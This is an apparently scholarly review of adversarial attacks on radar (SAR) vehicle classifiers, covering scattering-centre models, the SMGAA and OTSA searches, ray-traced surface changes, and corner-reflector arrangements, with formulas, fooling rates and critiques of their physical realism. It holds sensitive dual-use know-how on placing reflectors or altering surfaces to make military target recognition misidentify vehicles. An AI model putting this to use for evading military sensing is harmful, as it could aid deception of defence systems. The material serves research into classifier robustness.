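An attacker on the ground can choose objects but not pixel values, so searching for objects that fool a classifier requires a formula that turns an object's description into the pixels it would produce. *A parametric model for synthetic aperture radar measurements* (Gerry, Potter and colleagues, 1999) describes the echo from a structure as a function of the radar's frequency and viewing direction, with a few physically meaningful parameters. An engineer can fit this function to a measured image to learn what kind of structure produced each bright point. An attacker instead picks the parameters, computes the image they would give, adds it to the image of a vehicle and adjusts the parameters until the classifier misidentifies the vehicle.

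Dang and colleagues tried this in 2021 on a two-class support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and reported a fooling rate of 42 percent. In 2022, Peng and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks and ten classes with an algorithm called the Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA).

### The attributed scattering centre model

When the wavelength is much shorter than the object, the echo from a vehicle is roughly the sum of echoes from a limited number of separate structures, such as a gun barrel or the corner between a turret and a deck. The attributed scattering centre model uses the same formula for each of them:

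$$E(f,\phi) = A\left(j\frac{f}{f_c}\right)^{\alpha} e^{-j\frac{4\pi f}{c}(x\cos\phi + y\sin\phi)}\ \text{sinc}\!\left(\frac{2\pi f}{c}L\sin(\phi-\bar\phi)\right) e^{-2\pi f\gamma\sin\phi}.$$

Here $f$ is a frequency in the radar's band, $f_c$ is the centre frequency, and $\phi$ is the radar's viewing direction at each moment, measured from the middle of the pass. The function $\text{sinc}(u)$ is $\sin(u)/u$. The seven parameters are $A$, $x$, $y$, $\alpha$, $L$, $\bar\phi$ and $\gamma$.

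$A$ is the strength of the echo, and $x$ and $y$ are the scatterer's position in range and cross-range. Position affects only the phase of the echo. A point 1 m behind the centre of the scene returns a delayed echo, and its phase delay grows by 3.9 cycles from the bottom of the MSTAR frequency band to the top. Image formation converts this change in phase into a distance of 3.9 resolution cells. Cross-range works the same way, except that the phase changes with viewing direction instead of frequency.

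The exponent $\alpha$ describes how the echo's strength changes with frequency. It is 1 for flat plates that meet at right angles, whose echo strengthens as the frequency rises, and 0 for a sphere. The frequency rises by only about 6 percent over the MSTAR band, so $\alpha$ changes the strength by at most about that much.

The length $L$ and orientation $\bar\phi$ describe long, straight structures. Such a structure reflects like a mirror, returning a strong echo only when the radar views it almost exactly side-on. The sinc function models this and falls to zero where $L\sin(\phi-\bar\phi)$ equals half a wavelength, which for a structure 1 m long is 0.9 degrees from side-on. When $L = 0$, the sinc equals one at every angle and the structure is a point.

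The last parameter, $\gamma$, lets the strength of a point-like structure vary slowly with viewing direction. At the largest value Peng and colleagues allowed, it changes the strength by about 5 percent between the middle and edge of the aperture.

The table lists the eight structures the group used. Its last column gives the change in strength from the bottom to the top of the MSTAR band.

| Structure | $\alpha$ | Length $L$ | Change over the band |
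|---|---|---|---|
| Trihedral (three plates at right angles) | 1 | 0 | +6% |
| Top hat (upright cylinder on a plate) | 0.5 | 0 | +3% |
| Sphere | 0 | 0 | none |
| Diffraction at a corner | −1 | 0 | −6% |
| Dihedral (two plates at a right angle) | 1 | above 0 | +6% |
| Cylinder | 0.5 | above 0 | +3% |
| Edge seen side-on | 0 | above 0 | none |
| Diffraction at an edge | −0.5 | above 0 | −3% |

A dihedral, a cylinder and an edge therefore differ only in $\alpha$, so they look almost the same in an MSTAR image. A trihedral and a dihedral differ in length, which is visible because a long structure spreads across several pixels. When an attack returns a "trihedral" at some position, a sphere of equal strength would work almost as well. The attacker learns where to put a bright scatterer and how long it should be, but not which shape to build.

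### From the model to an image

Peng and colleagues turn the formula into pixels in five steps:

1. Compute the echo of every scatterer at 85 frequencies and 85 directions, and add the complex values.
2. Resample the result from this fan-shaped grid to a rectangular one, with coordinates $f\cos\phi$ and $f\sin\phi$.
3. Apply a window to suppress the sidelobes.
4. Surround the 85×85 samples with zeros to make 128×128, which brings the pixels closer together.
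5. Take the two-dimensional inverse Fourier transform, and then the magnitude of each pixel.

The whole chain is differentiable, so a computer can carry the gradient of the classifier's loss from the pixels back to the parameters. If $I_p$ is the value that the scatterers add to pixel $p$, and $\theta$ is any one parameter, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_p}\,\frac{\partial I_p}{\partial\theta}.$$

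Three scatterers have 21 parameters, compared with the 7,744 pixel values that an ordinary attack can change.

The formula has no parameter for height, so the attacker has to correct for layover. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a reflector on the roof of a 2.4 m vehicle appears almost four pixels too close to the radar. Rigling and Moses built three-dimensional versions for six shapes, including the trihedral, dihedral and cylinder, and these agreed well with detailed simulations, but SMGAA uses the two-dimensional version.

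### How SMGAA searches

SMGAA looks for the parameters $\Theta$ of up to three scatterers that maximise the classifier's loss,

$$\max_{\Theta}\ L\big(x + I(\Theta),\,y\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \theta_{\min}\le\Theta\le\theta_{\max}.$$

Following the gradient alone works badly for positioning scatterers. A scatterer changes only the pixels around its peak, so the gradient contains little information about a better position ten pixels away, and a search that starts in a poor position tends to stay there. Peng's group dealt with this in several ways.

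Each scatterer starts at a random pixel of the vehicle or its shadow, as marked in the SARBake segmentation. Its type is drawn at random from the eight in the table. The parameters that define the type stay fixed, and the others get random values within the limits.

At each step they move the parameters in the direction that raises the loss, by a random amount:

$$\Theta^{*} = \text{Clip}\big(\Theta + \tau\, s\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\Theta L)\big), \qquad s \sim \mathcal{N}(S,\sigma^2),$$

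where $\tau$ is zero for the fixed parameters. For positions, the average step $S$ starts at half a pixel and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.43 pixels. About one early step in eight therefore goes against the gradient, which helps the search leave a local peak.

The new parameters replace the old ones if the step raises the loss, and with a probability of one half if it doesn't. Because it accepts some steps that don't raise the loss, the search can move past the first peak it reaches, where a greedy search would stop. After each successful step, the average step size moves halfway towards the size of that step.

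The group runs 100 of these searches in parallel on each image, independently of one another, for up to 90 steps. All the searches stop once one candidate pushes the probability of the true class below 0.1. A ten-class classifier must then be wrong, because the other nine classes share more than 0.9, so at least one has more than 0.1. An image can require 9,000 gradient computations, as many as in the earlier Carlini–Wagner example.

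The attack's success depends most on where the scatterers start. In a smaller test with 100 images and one scatterer, the attack fooled the eight networks 45.6 percent of the time on average when the scatterer started on the vehicle or its shadow, 34.0 percent when it started anywhere in the image, and 20.9 percent when it started in the background. Kim and colleagues had found that the background was the most effective region for tiny changes to thousands of pixels, which can add up over a large area, but a single bright spot has to hit something the network depends on.

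### What one, two and three scatterers achieve

The main test used the 1,000 images that all eight networks classify correctly. The table gives the fooling rates.

| Network | One scatterer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.3% | 87.4% | 93.0% |
| VGG11 | 49.5% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| ResNet50 | 50.2% | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.8% | 69.0% | 81.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.5% | 62.8% | 74.8% |
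| AConvNet | 60.4% | 82.4% | 91.9% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 59.2% | 79.4% | 88.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 59.6% | 83.9% | 92.3% |
| Average | 53.7% | 77.1% | 87.2% |

In each result, the attacker has the network's weights and designs new scatterers for every image. The errors cluster in certain classes, as they do for pixel attacks. For example, networks mostly mistook the D7 bulldozer for the ZIL-131 truck, the ZSU-234 or the T-62.

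Long scatterers worked much better than point-like ones, with an average of 57.5 percent for a single scatterer against about 22 percent. Peng and colleagues attribute this to long scatterers changing more pixels. But long scatterers, unlike point-like ones, must be aimed precisely. The search only covers orientations within 1.5 degrees of side-on, and by the formula a 1 m dihedral that is 5 degrees off returns less than 6 percent of its peak strength. An attacker therefore needs to know the radar's direction to within a degree or two to get the best results.

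The group also allowed no scatterer to be brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle. Relaxing this limit by 0.5 dB, or about 6 percent in amplitude, raised the average for one scatterer from 45.6 to 69.0 percent in the smaller test, and relaxing it by 1.5 dB raised it to 79.3 percent. SAR processing usually ends by dividing the image by its maximum, so a scatterer brighter than the vehicle dims everything else, by 16 percent at 1.5 dB. A real attacker need not obey this limit, so in this respect the main results are conservative.

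When the group changed the parameters of finished scatterers, all five possible values of $\alpha$ gave the same fooling rate, as expected from how little $\alpha$ changes the response over the band. Making a scatterer much stronger or much weaker reduced the fooling rate. Moving it did too, and shifts in range reduced the rate more than shifts in cross-range.

### Comparison with pixel attacks

Peng and colleagues compared the scatterers with ordinary pixel attacks, before and after altering the images with white noise (standard deviation 0.01), a Gaussian blur, or a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The table gives fooling rates averaged over the eight networks, with the pixel attacks' limits matched to three scatterers. The last column is the average rate on networks other than the one attacked. SVA is the group's speckle-variant attack,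 here with an $\ell_2$ limit.

| Attack | Undisturbed | Noise | Gaussian filter | Median filter | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGAA, three scatterers | 87.2% | 86.8% | 70.4% | 62.7% | 25.7% |
| PGD ($\ell_\infty$) | 53.8% | 49.4% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| PGD ($\ell_0$) | 80.4% | 80.0% | 39.8% | 0.2% | 44.3% |
| SVA ($\ell_2$) | 85.6% | 85.1% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 38.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.8% | 19.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

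The comparison with ordinary PGD favors the scatterers. The group set PGD's $\ell_\infty$ limit to the average change per pixel that the scatterers cause, which is 1.4/255 for three scatterers on an 88×88 image. A perturbation within this limit has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.48, while the scatterers have 3.58. At this limit PGD fooled AConvNet on only 5.3 percent of images. In a separate test with the limit raised to 4/255, PGD reduced AConvNet's accuracy from 98.1 to 41.9 percent. The table therefore gives little evidence on whether scatterers are stronger than pixel changes in general. SVA had the same $\ell_2$ budget as the scatterers, and it did far better than a single scatterer (80.0 against 53.7 percent) and about as well as three.

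A median filter removes isolated bright pixels, so it reduces the success rate of the $\ell_0$ version of PGD, which changes fewer than 1.5 percent of the pixels, from 80.4 to 0.2 percent. The rate is close to zero, so the filter itself causes almost no errors. A scatterer's peak covers several neighbouring pixels, and much of it remains after filtering, as Peng and colleagues had expected of perturbations built from a scattering model.

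But SVA, a pixel attack with no physical meaning, survives both filters better than the scatterers do. It blurs its gradient with a 15×15 kernel and keeps the perturbation on the target. Robustness to filtering seems to come from making large, smooth, concentrated changes. A scattering model produces such changes automatically, but other attacks can produce them too.

The disturbances were also milder than the changes a second radar pass would cause. The group did not redraw the speckle or rotate the vehicle by a degree, either of which would change the image more than white noise of 0.01.

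The scatterers transferred modestly to unseen networks. Those generated on VGG11 fooled the other seven networks 33.0 percent of the time on average, and SqueezeNet was fooled most often, at 35.7 percent. The $\ell_0$ attack and SVA both transferred better.

### Can a scatterer sit in a shadow?

SMGAA can place scatterers in the vehicle's shadow, and doing so often makes the attack more effective. Peng and colleagues ran a hundred attacks on each image and added up the final scatterer positions. The most sensitive places were mainly the shadowed parts of the target and the background, along with the sides of the target. The group suggests that networks learn the vehicle's outline and react strongly when it changes. A bright spot in the shadow would change that outline.

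The radar beam doesn't reach the ground in the vehicle's shadow, so a reflector placed there returns nothing. Lemeire and colleagues say for this reason that SMGAA's perturbations may not be physically realisable. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, give two more reasons to keep scatterers on the vehicle. The shadow moves when the radar looks from another direction, so a position inside it works for only one direction. An object attached to the vehicle also moves with it.

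The objection holds for low objects, but the shadow only reaches a certain height. Behind a vehicle 2.4 m tall, with the radar at 15 degrees, the beam passes 1.6 m above the ground at a distance of 3 m. A reflector on a pole just above that height would return an echo and would appear in the image about 2.6 m behind the vehicle, well inside the shadow. The attacker could use stands or masts for this, but they would make the position more conspicuous on the ground and would be useful from few directions. Some of SMGAA's shadow scatterers could therefore be physically built, but SMGAA doesn't calculate the height they would need, and the published fooling rates don't separate their effect from that of the scatterers on the vehicle.

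### The On-Target Scatterer Attack

Ye and colleagues changed the search so that it keeps scatterers on the vehicle. Their On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA) uses the same scattering model and the same limits on the parameters, and adds a positioning score to the objective:

$$\max_{\Theta}\ L\big(x+I(\Theta),\,y\big) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(x_i,y_i),$$

$$S(u,v) = \min\Big(\sum_{(u',v')\in M} e^{-\frac{(u-u')^2+(v-v')^2}{2\sigma^2}},\ S_{\max}\Big),$$

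where $M$ is the set of pixels that belong to the vehicle and $N$ is the number of scatterers. The sum places a small Gaussian hill on every vehicle pixel. The minimum cuts the hills off at a common height, so that all positions on the vehicle score the same and the score does not favour its middle.

OTSA uses $\sigma = 0.4$ pixels, $S_{\max} = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$. With these values the plateau ends almost exactly at the outer edge of the outermost vehicle pixels. On the plateau the score is flat, so the attack follows only the classifier's loss. One pixel outside the vehicle, the score has dropped to about 0.05 and its slope pulls the scatterer back. Two pixels outside, the slope is thousands of times weaker and the pull is negligible. The score can therefore stop a scatterer at the edge of the vehicle but can't retrieve one that has jumped farther out, so it matters that OTSA starts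 every scatterer on the vehicle. The search ends when all scatterers are on the vehicle and the confidence in the true class is low, for example under 10 percent.

Ye and colleagues tested OTSA on eight convolutional networks and the graph neural network that their group had attacked with FGSM. They used 100 MSTAR images, ten per class, that all nine networks classified correctly. They report significantly higher success rates than SMGAA's with one, two and three scatterers, but they show the rates only in a bar chart and give no figures in the text.

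The comparison is also harsh on SMGAA. Before testing each image, the group deleted every scatterer that was not on the vehicle, although SMGAA had chosen its positions without this rule. With a single scatterer, deletion leaves the original image, which the classifier gets right, so SMGAA's success rate could not exceed the share of its scatterers that landed on the vehicle. A fairer baseline would have been SMGAA with its starting positions and movements limited to the vehicle. The test shows that an attack designed without the placement rule fails when the rule is enforced afterwards, but it doesn't show how much the positioning score adds to a search that obeys the rule in a simpler way.

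### Does adding images equal adding signals?

Peng and colleagues treat adding the scatterers' image to the vehicle's image as equivalent to adding the signals. The claim is correct for the scatterers among themselves. The simulation adds their complex echoes before the transform, so two scatterers in neighbouring pixels can strengthen or cancel each other. It fails for the vehicle, because the simulation uses only the magnitude of its image. With $X$ for the complex image of the vehicle and $R_i$ for that of scatterer $i$, the simulation computes the left side of

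$$|X| + \Big|\sum_i R_i\Big| \ \ge\ \Big|X + \sum_i R_i\Big|,$$

and a radar would record the right side. The two are equal only where the echoes are in phase or where one of them is zero.

OTSA also adds its scatterers to the magnitude image. Its placement rule makes their positions more realistic but puts every scatterer on the vehicle, where adding magnitudes is least reliable, so the placement dispute is harder to settle.

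Peng and colleagues found that scatterers remain effective despite small position errors, measured in pixels, and concluded that attackers have some leeway in practice. But as in the earlier example of two echoes sharing a pixel, moving a reflector by less than a centimetre can turn brightening into darkening, and a simulation that omits the vehicle's phase can't capture this.

The sum also leaves out blocking. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a reflector 0.3 m high on a flat deck casts a radar shadow 1.1 m long, but adding the reflector's image to the original doesn't remove the echoes from that strip. For scatterers that coincide with bright parts of the vehicle, Peng and colleagues suggest coatings that strengthen the existing reflection instead of separate objects. That would avoid most of the blocking but restrict the attacker to parts that are already bright.

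Neither study recomputes its fooling rates with the vehicle's phase included, so it isn't known how far the rates would fall.

Lemeire and colleagues model the reflectors and the radar in much more detail, but they also write the perturbed image as the clean image plus the reflectors' image. They justify this by the linearity of the processing. However, they describe taking the magnitude as the last step in producing the reflectors' image, which suggests that their simulation has the same gap.

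### Other attacks built on scatterers

Some researchers have used the scattering model only to choose which pixels to change. Lemeire and colleagues include 2023 attacks by Qin's and Zhou's groups in this category, and call them digital because neither group explains how anyone would deploy the change. Describing a perturbation as a set of scatterers makes a physical version more plausible but does not guarantee one.

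Cui, Guo and colleagues, in *Physics-oriented adversarial attacks on SAR image target recognition*, instead added the scatterers to a physical model of the target and simulated the image again. They used SAR-BagNet, a classifier that shows which parts of an image it relies on, to find the most important regions, and these set the position and size of the scatterers. An optimiser with a changing step size then adjusted the scatterers' electromagnetic, structural and texture parameters. The classifier's accuracy on the simulated images fell from 100 to 14.4 percent. *A physics-orientd method for attacking SAR images using salient regions*, which reports the same figures and is probably another version of the study, describes the scatterers as masking the salient regions.

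Re-simulating the scene could capture the interference and blocking that SMGAA leaves out, depending on the simulator. It also means the classifier handled only simulated images, which it classified perfectly before the attack. The drop to 14.4 percent accuracy shows how well the method works in simulation, and a network trained on measured images might behave differently.

Lemeire and colleagues review several more attacks, which differ mainly in where they place the objects and how they compute the echo. Yu's group (2023) put "SAR stickers" on the target's surface, guided by maps of the regions that most influence the network, but did not explain clearly how a sticker changes the image. Zhang's group (2024) used stickers and corner reflectors both on and around the target. They assumed that the added echoes are strong, which permits a simple scattering model, and processed them with the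 range-Doppler algorithm. Ma's group (2025) placed reflectors measuring 0.4 by 0.4 by 0.2 m only around the target.

SAR-PATT, by Luo's group (2025), attached triangular pieces of reflective material to the target and computed the image with RaySAR, a ray-tracing simulator. Its objective rewards misclassification and penalises the size of the perturbation. Ray tracing follows the radar signal between the added material and the vehicle, but it needs the reflective properties of every surface, and Lemeire and colleagues point out that such data are scarce. Because they had no suitable simulator, they returned to MSTAR and added their reflectors to its finished images.

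## What does imaging geometry allow a reflector to do?

An attacker can try to fool a camera by sticking a printed pattern on an object. The camera records the colour of each point on the surface, so the ink sets the pixel values almost directly. *SAR-PATT* (Luo et al., 2024) explains that this fails against radar because SAR pixels record how strongly the scene scatters microwaves back, which a printed pattern doesn't change.

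A coat of ink or paint is perhaps 0.1 mm thick, about 1/300 of the MSTAR radar's 3.1 cm wavelength. The wave passes through it and reflects from the metal underneath, so red and green paint look the same in the image. The resolution is also too coarse to show a printed design, since a sticker one metre wide covers only about three resolution cells in each direction.

Shape and orientation matter much more. A steel plate with bumps of about a millimetre acts like a mirror at this wavelength. It reflects nearly all the energy in one direction, so the radar records a strong echo only if that direction leads back to the antenna. A flat plate 0.3 m square returns a strong echo when it faces the radar exactly, but turning it by 3 degrees makes the echo vanish. Flat plates are therefore of little use to an attacker who doesn't know where the radar will be.

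### Three plates at right angles

A trihedral corner reflector solves this problem. It consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the floor and two walls in the corner of a room. Each bounce reverses one component of the wave's direction, so a wave that bounces off all three plates travels back the way it came.

All the triple-bounce paths are also as long as the round trip to the corner where the plates meet, so the returning waves add in phase and the reflector appears as a single bright point at that corner. *SAAIPAA* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the SAIPAS paper, lists the formulas for every path. The triple-bounce formulas contain no phase term, but the single- and double-bounce formulas contain a phase that varies across the plate, so those echoes mostly cancel except from a few viewing directions.

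Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section $\sigma$, the cross-sectional area of a large metal sphere that would return an equally strong echo. For a flat plate of area $A$ that faces the radar, $\sigma = 4\pi A^2/\lambda^2$. A trihedral with square plates of side $a$, viewed along its axis of symmetry (the boresight), fills a hexagon of area $\sqrt{3}\,a^2$. Putting that area into the formula gives

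$$\sigma_{\max} = \frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}.$$

With $a = 0.3$ m and a frequency of 9.6 GHz, the radar cross section $\sigma$ is about 310 m², the same as that of a metal sphere 20 m across. A pixel's brightness in a magnitude image depends on the echo's amplitude, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma}$ and therefore to $a^2$, so doubling the side of the plates quadruples the amplitude.

### How the echo changes with direction

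Away from boresight, some of the waves that enter the reflector miss one of the plates, and the useful area shrinks. Let $l \le m \le n$ be the components of the viewing direction along the three edges where the plates meet. For square plates, geometry gives a useful area of

$$A = a^2\, l\left(4 - \frac{n}{m}\right) \quad\text{if } m \ge n/2.$$

At boresight, all three components are $1/\sqrt{3}$, so the formula gives $\sqrt{3}\,a^2$. The table shows the formula's values for a reflector with 0.3 m plates as the radar moves sideways.

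| Radar's azimuth from boresight | Radar cross-section | Amplitude, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 310 m² | 100% |
| 10° | 185 m² | 77% |
| 20° | 92 m² | 54% |
| 30° | 32 m² | 32% |
| 40° | 4 m² | 11% |
| 45° | 0 | 0 |

A triple bounce is possible over a span of 90 degrees, and Lemeire and colleagues use that figure to decide how many reflectors they need. But the echo varies a lot across the span, dropping to half its peak power 13 degrees from boresight. At the edge of the span, the radar faces one upright plate squarely, and a double bounce between that plate and the base returns a strong echo, but only within a few degrees.

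The radar's elevation angle also affects how much power a reflector returns. The boresight of a reflector standing flat on the ground points 35 degrees above the horizontal, but most MSTAR images were taken at depression angles of 15 and 17 degrees. At 15 degrees, the flat reflector returns a fifth of its peak power, so an attacker has to tilt it towards the horizon.

A corner reflector lets an attacker add one bright point to the image at a chosen location, visible over about 90° of azimuth. Four reflectors can cover all azimuths, but they cannot reliably darken a pixel.

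### The "pseudo-physical" charge

Attacks such as SMGAA model scatterers with a formula but ignore much of this geometry. Ruan and colleagues call such attacks pseudo-physical because they leave out the imaging process and so alter a two-dimensional image rather than a three-dimensional scene. The researchers propose either changing how the target scatters radar waves or transmitting interference with finely controlled amplitude and phase. The interference would need a jammer or an electronically switched surface.

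*SAR-AE-SFP*, led by the survey's second author, Cui, adds the objection that the earlier attacks start from a single still image, so they don't model how the perturbation changes as the target moves. This is the more serious objection because SMGAA designs new scatterers for every image, so an attacker would have to rebuild the arrangement for every degree of the radar's position to reproduce the published fooling rates.

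The complaint about the imaging process is only partly fair, since SMGAA does simulate the imaging of its scatterers, though not of the vehicle.

### Changing the vehicle's surface in simulation

Cui's group answered its own objection by simulating the whole scene. The ray tracer RaySAR takes a three-dimensional computer model of a vehicle made of tens of thousands of small flat faces. It follows rays from the radar as they bounce between the faces, and it calculates the strength of each echo with two formulas from optics, for mirror-like and diffuse reflection:

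$$I_s = F_s\,(\vec N\cdot\vec H)^{1/F_r}, \qquad I_d = F_d\, I_{\text{sig}}\,(\vec N\cdot\vec L)^{F_b}.$$

Here $\vec N$ is perpendicular to the face, $\vec L$ points towards the radar, $\vec H$ bisects the directions of the incoming and outgoing rays, and $I_{\text{sig}}$ is the strength of the incoming signal. $F_r$ describes the roughness of the face, $F_b$ is a brightness factor, and $F_s$ and $F_d$ are the mirror-like and diffuse reflection coefficients. RaySAR sets each echo's range to half its total path length.

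The attack changes $F_s$ and $F_d$ for each face by mixing them with the values for the ground. In outline,

$$F_{\text{adv}} = (1-w)\,F_{\text{vehicle}} + w\,F_{\text{ground}},$$

where the weight $w$ varies from face to face. At $w=0$ the face keeps its own reflection, and at $w=1$ it reflects like the ground. A search picks the weights that most raise the classifier's loss. RaySAR provides no gradients, so the group estimates them by nudging one batch of faces (a twentieth of the total), rendering the images again and dividing the change in loss by the size of the nudge. One set of weights has to work for 36 views of the vehicle, ten degrees apart, at a single elevation angle of 15 degrees.

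The classifiers also trained on RaySAR images and reached 100 percent accuracy, with views one degree apart split at random into training and test sets. The table shows a ResNet50's accuracy on the 36 views after two kinds of change to the surface.

| Vehicle | Random changes | Optimised changes |
|---|---|---|
| BRDM-2 | 100% | 0% |
| 2S1 | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| ZIL-131 | 100% | 13.9% |
| T-72 | 100% | 16.7% |
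| ZSU-234 | 100% | 80.6% |
| BTR-60 | 100% | 100% |

Random changes had almost no effect, so the choice of weights matters. But the attack can only make the vehicle look more like the ground, and the group did not test fading the whole vehicle by a comparable amount, so it is unclear how much of the effect is deception and how much is ordinary camouflage. The group suggests that the attack failed completely on the BTR-60 because that vehicle's outline and texture are unusually distinctive. Another possibility is that the network labels faint vehicles as BTR-60s, in which case fading a real one would not cause an error.

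On the T-72, the attack succeeded on 58 to 100 percent of the views against eight convolutional networks, but on only 17 and 31 percent against two transformers. When the group used the same T-72 surface for all 360 viewing directions, the average success rate over ten networks was 84.2 percent in the best 60-degree sector and 48.0 percent in the worst. The group attributes the difference to the position of the simulated radar. The frontal armour could also explain it, because changing that part alone had a larger effect than changing any other, and it faces the radar from only some directions.

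The assumptions about materials are the weakest part. A real surface would need tens of thousands of small patches, each with its own reflection coefficients, and the search does not check whether any material has those coefficients. If a vehicle has about 100 m² of surface and its model has 50,000 faces, each face is about 4.5 cm across, or one and a half wavelengths. Ray optics is reliable only for surfaces much larger than a wavelength. The published formulas also give each echo a strength and a position but no phase, so as written they leave out interference between echoes, an effect SMGAA also leaves out for the vehicle.

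### From image to surface

*SAR-PATT* comes largely from the same researchers and also uses RaySAR. Lemeire and colleagues describe its attack as adding triangular reflective materials, but the triangles are the faces of the computer model, whose surface properties the attack changes. It proceeds in two stages:

1. RaySAR lists the points where rays scatter, with a position and an intensity for each. The step from this list to a finished image is differentiable, so the group uses gradients to change the intensities until the classifier errs.
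2. The group traces each changed point back to the face it came from, converts the new intensity into reflection coefficients for that face, and renders the altered vehicle again.

The first stage is much faster with gradients than with nudging groups of faces. The second stage tests whether the perturbation survives a new rendering, which will not reproduce the desired intensities exactly because a face also reflects rays to other faces and appears in other views.

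The group reports an average fooling rate of up to 99.02 percent after the first stage and 97.87 percent after the second, over three objects and six networks. Perturbations made on VGG-16 fooled the other five networks 77.5 percent of the time. The small drop between stages suggests that the conversion back to the surface works well inside the simulator. The second figure comes from a new rendering in RaySAR, although the abstract describes it as a result "in the physical world".

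The choice of objects may also have made the task easier. The group added a car, a jeep and a van to the ten MSTAR vehicles, and presumably rendered these three with RaySAR, since the attack needs a three-dimensional model of its target. If so, the classifier trained on ten measured classes and three simulated ones, and could learn to recognise the simulated classes partly by how simulated images look. That would be little evidence of how well it separates real vehicles.

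### One arrangement for every direction

Lemeire and colleagues keep the measured MSTAR image of the vehicle and simulate only the reflectors. Their attacker does not know where the radar will be, so each vehicle needs one arrangement of reflectors that works from all sides.

Each reflector has a position $(x_i, y_i)$ on the ground plan, a tilt and a heading. In the first version of the paper the headings are evenly spaced, so a single number fixes all of them and four reflectors have 13 free parameters. Writing $\Theta$ for these parameters, the attacker solves

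$$\max_{\Theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\Big(f\big(I_n + R_n(\Theta)\big),\,y\Big),$$

where $I_n$ is the measured image from the $n$-th direction, $R_n(\Theta)$ is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same direction, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ the true class. With $N=1$ this is essentially SMGAA's objective. The average changes which positions are worthwhile, because a spot that fools the network from one direction but not from its neighbours adds little.

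In the first version, the sum includes one image for every 10 degrees of azimuth at each depression angle in the data, or 72 to 144 images per vehicle. The group then tested the arrangement on other images, spaced 2.5 degrees apart.

### Simulating the reflector

To compute $R_n$, the group follows the signal through the radar:

1. The radar transmits a chirp from each point on a straight flight path.
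2. Each reflector returns a delayed copy of the chirp. For the delay, the model treats the reflector as a point.
3. The strength of the copy is the sum of 15 contributions, three from single bounces, six from double bounces and six from triple bounces.
4. The simulated receiver records only the horizontally polarised part of the field, as the MSTAR radar did, and removes the carrier frequency.
5. The range-Doppler algorithm focuses the recording into an image.

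The third step uses two approximations. Geometrical optics treats the early bounces as mirror reflections and works out which part of the last plate the wave reaches. Physical optics then computes the electric currents that the wave drives in that part, and the field that those currents send back to the radar. For a perfectly conducting plate, the current density is

$$\vec J = 2\,\hat n \times \vec H,$$

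where $\hat n$ is the direction perpendicular to the plate and $\vec H$ is the magnetic field of the arriving wave. The method comes from Polycarpou, Balanis and Birtcher, whose predictions agreed closely with measurements of real trihedrals. This makes the reflector the best-supported component of any simulated attack described so far.

### The genetic search

The search needs no gradients. It starts with a random population of arrangements and scores each one by its average loss over all the training views. To build the next population, it picks the best arrangement from each of several small random groups, mixes the parameters of pairs of these winners and randomly alters some of the results. Repeating this lets the population cross flat regions and sudden jumps in the loss that would stop a gradient method.

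The first version calls the method differential evolution, although it lists settings typical of a genetic algorithm, such as tournament selection. With 40 arrangements and 60 rounds, the search scores about 2,400 arrangements per vehicle. Each arrangement requires classifying 72 to 144 images, for a total of 170,000 to 350,000 classifications per vehicle. The search reached a fooling rate of 60.8 percent before tuning, against 58.7 percent for particle swarm optimisation and 52.1 percent for Bayesian optimisation. The group let each method run until its loss stopped improving, but the Bayesian search scored at most about 850 arrangements.

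Nine further combinations of settings gave between 59.1 and 65.8 percent. The group kept the best, so the 65.8 percent may be partly luck. Fixing every reflector at the tilt of one that stands flat lowered the rate from 65.8 to 57.6 percent, as expected from the geometry of a radar that mostly images at 15 to 17 degrees.

### What the reflectors achieve

The revised paper reports a fooling rate of 69.1 percent against AConvNet with four reflectors. Reflectors in random positions fooled the network only 7.4 percent of the time, so adding bright points is usually not enough and their positions matter. The first version does not test random positions. The table compares the average fooling rates in the two versions.

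| Arrangement | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | – | 7.4% |
| Three reflectors | – | 40.7% |
| Four reflectors | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors | 88.3% | 82.2% |

The rise for four reflectors and the fall for eight are hard to interpret because, between versions, the group halved the reflectors' brightness relative to the vehicle and changed the images it used to measure success. Dimmer reflectors should lower both rates, so something else must have improved the result for four.

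The span of a reflector explains much of the pattern in the table. Three reflectors cover at most 270 degrees, so none is visible to the radar from a quarter of all directions. If three worked as well as four wherever one was visible, the rate would be about 52 percent. This gap in coverage therefore accounts for more than half, but not all, of the drop to 40.7 percent.

Four reflectors cover every direction, but not evenly. From a third of all directions, the nearest boresight is more than 30 degrees away and the echo has less than a third of its peak amplitude. Some of the failures probably come from these directions. With eight evenly spaced reflectors, the nearest boresight is never more than 22.5 degrees away, and the amplitude never falls below about half of its peak. Two of the eight are also visible from almost every direction, so the search can position two bright points.

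The reflector positions also work well at viewing directions between those used in the search. In the first version, the group reduced the training views from one every 10 degrees to one every 90 degrees, and the arrangement still fooled AConvNet 52.5 percent of the time. The group reasons that small changes in direction mostly rotate the image, and that a network trained to ignore small rotations will also ignore them when a reflector is present.

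### Transfer to other networks

Four reflectors did better against some of the other networks when the group had access to their weights, fooling DenseNet121 and ResNet50 more than 80 percent of the time in the first version. MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool in every setting. An arrangement made for AConvNet fooled AlexNet 73.5 percent of the time, more often than it fooled AConvNet itself, which suggests that AlexNet is easier to fool.

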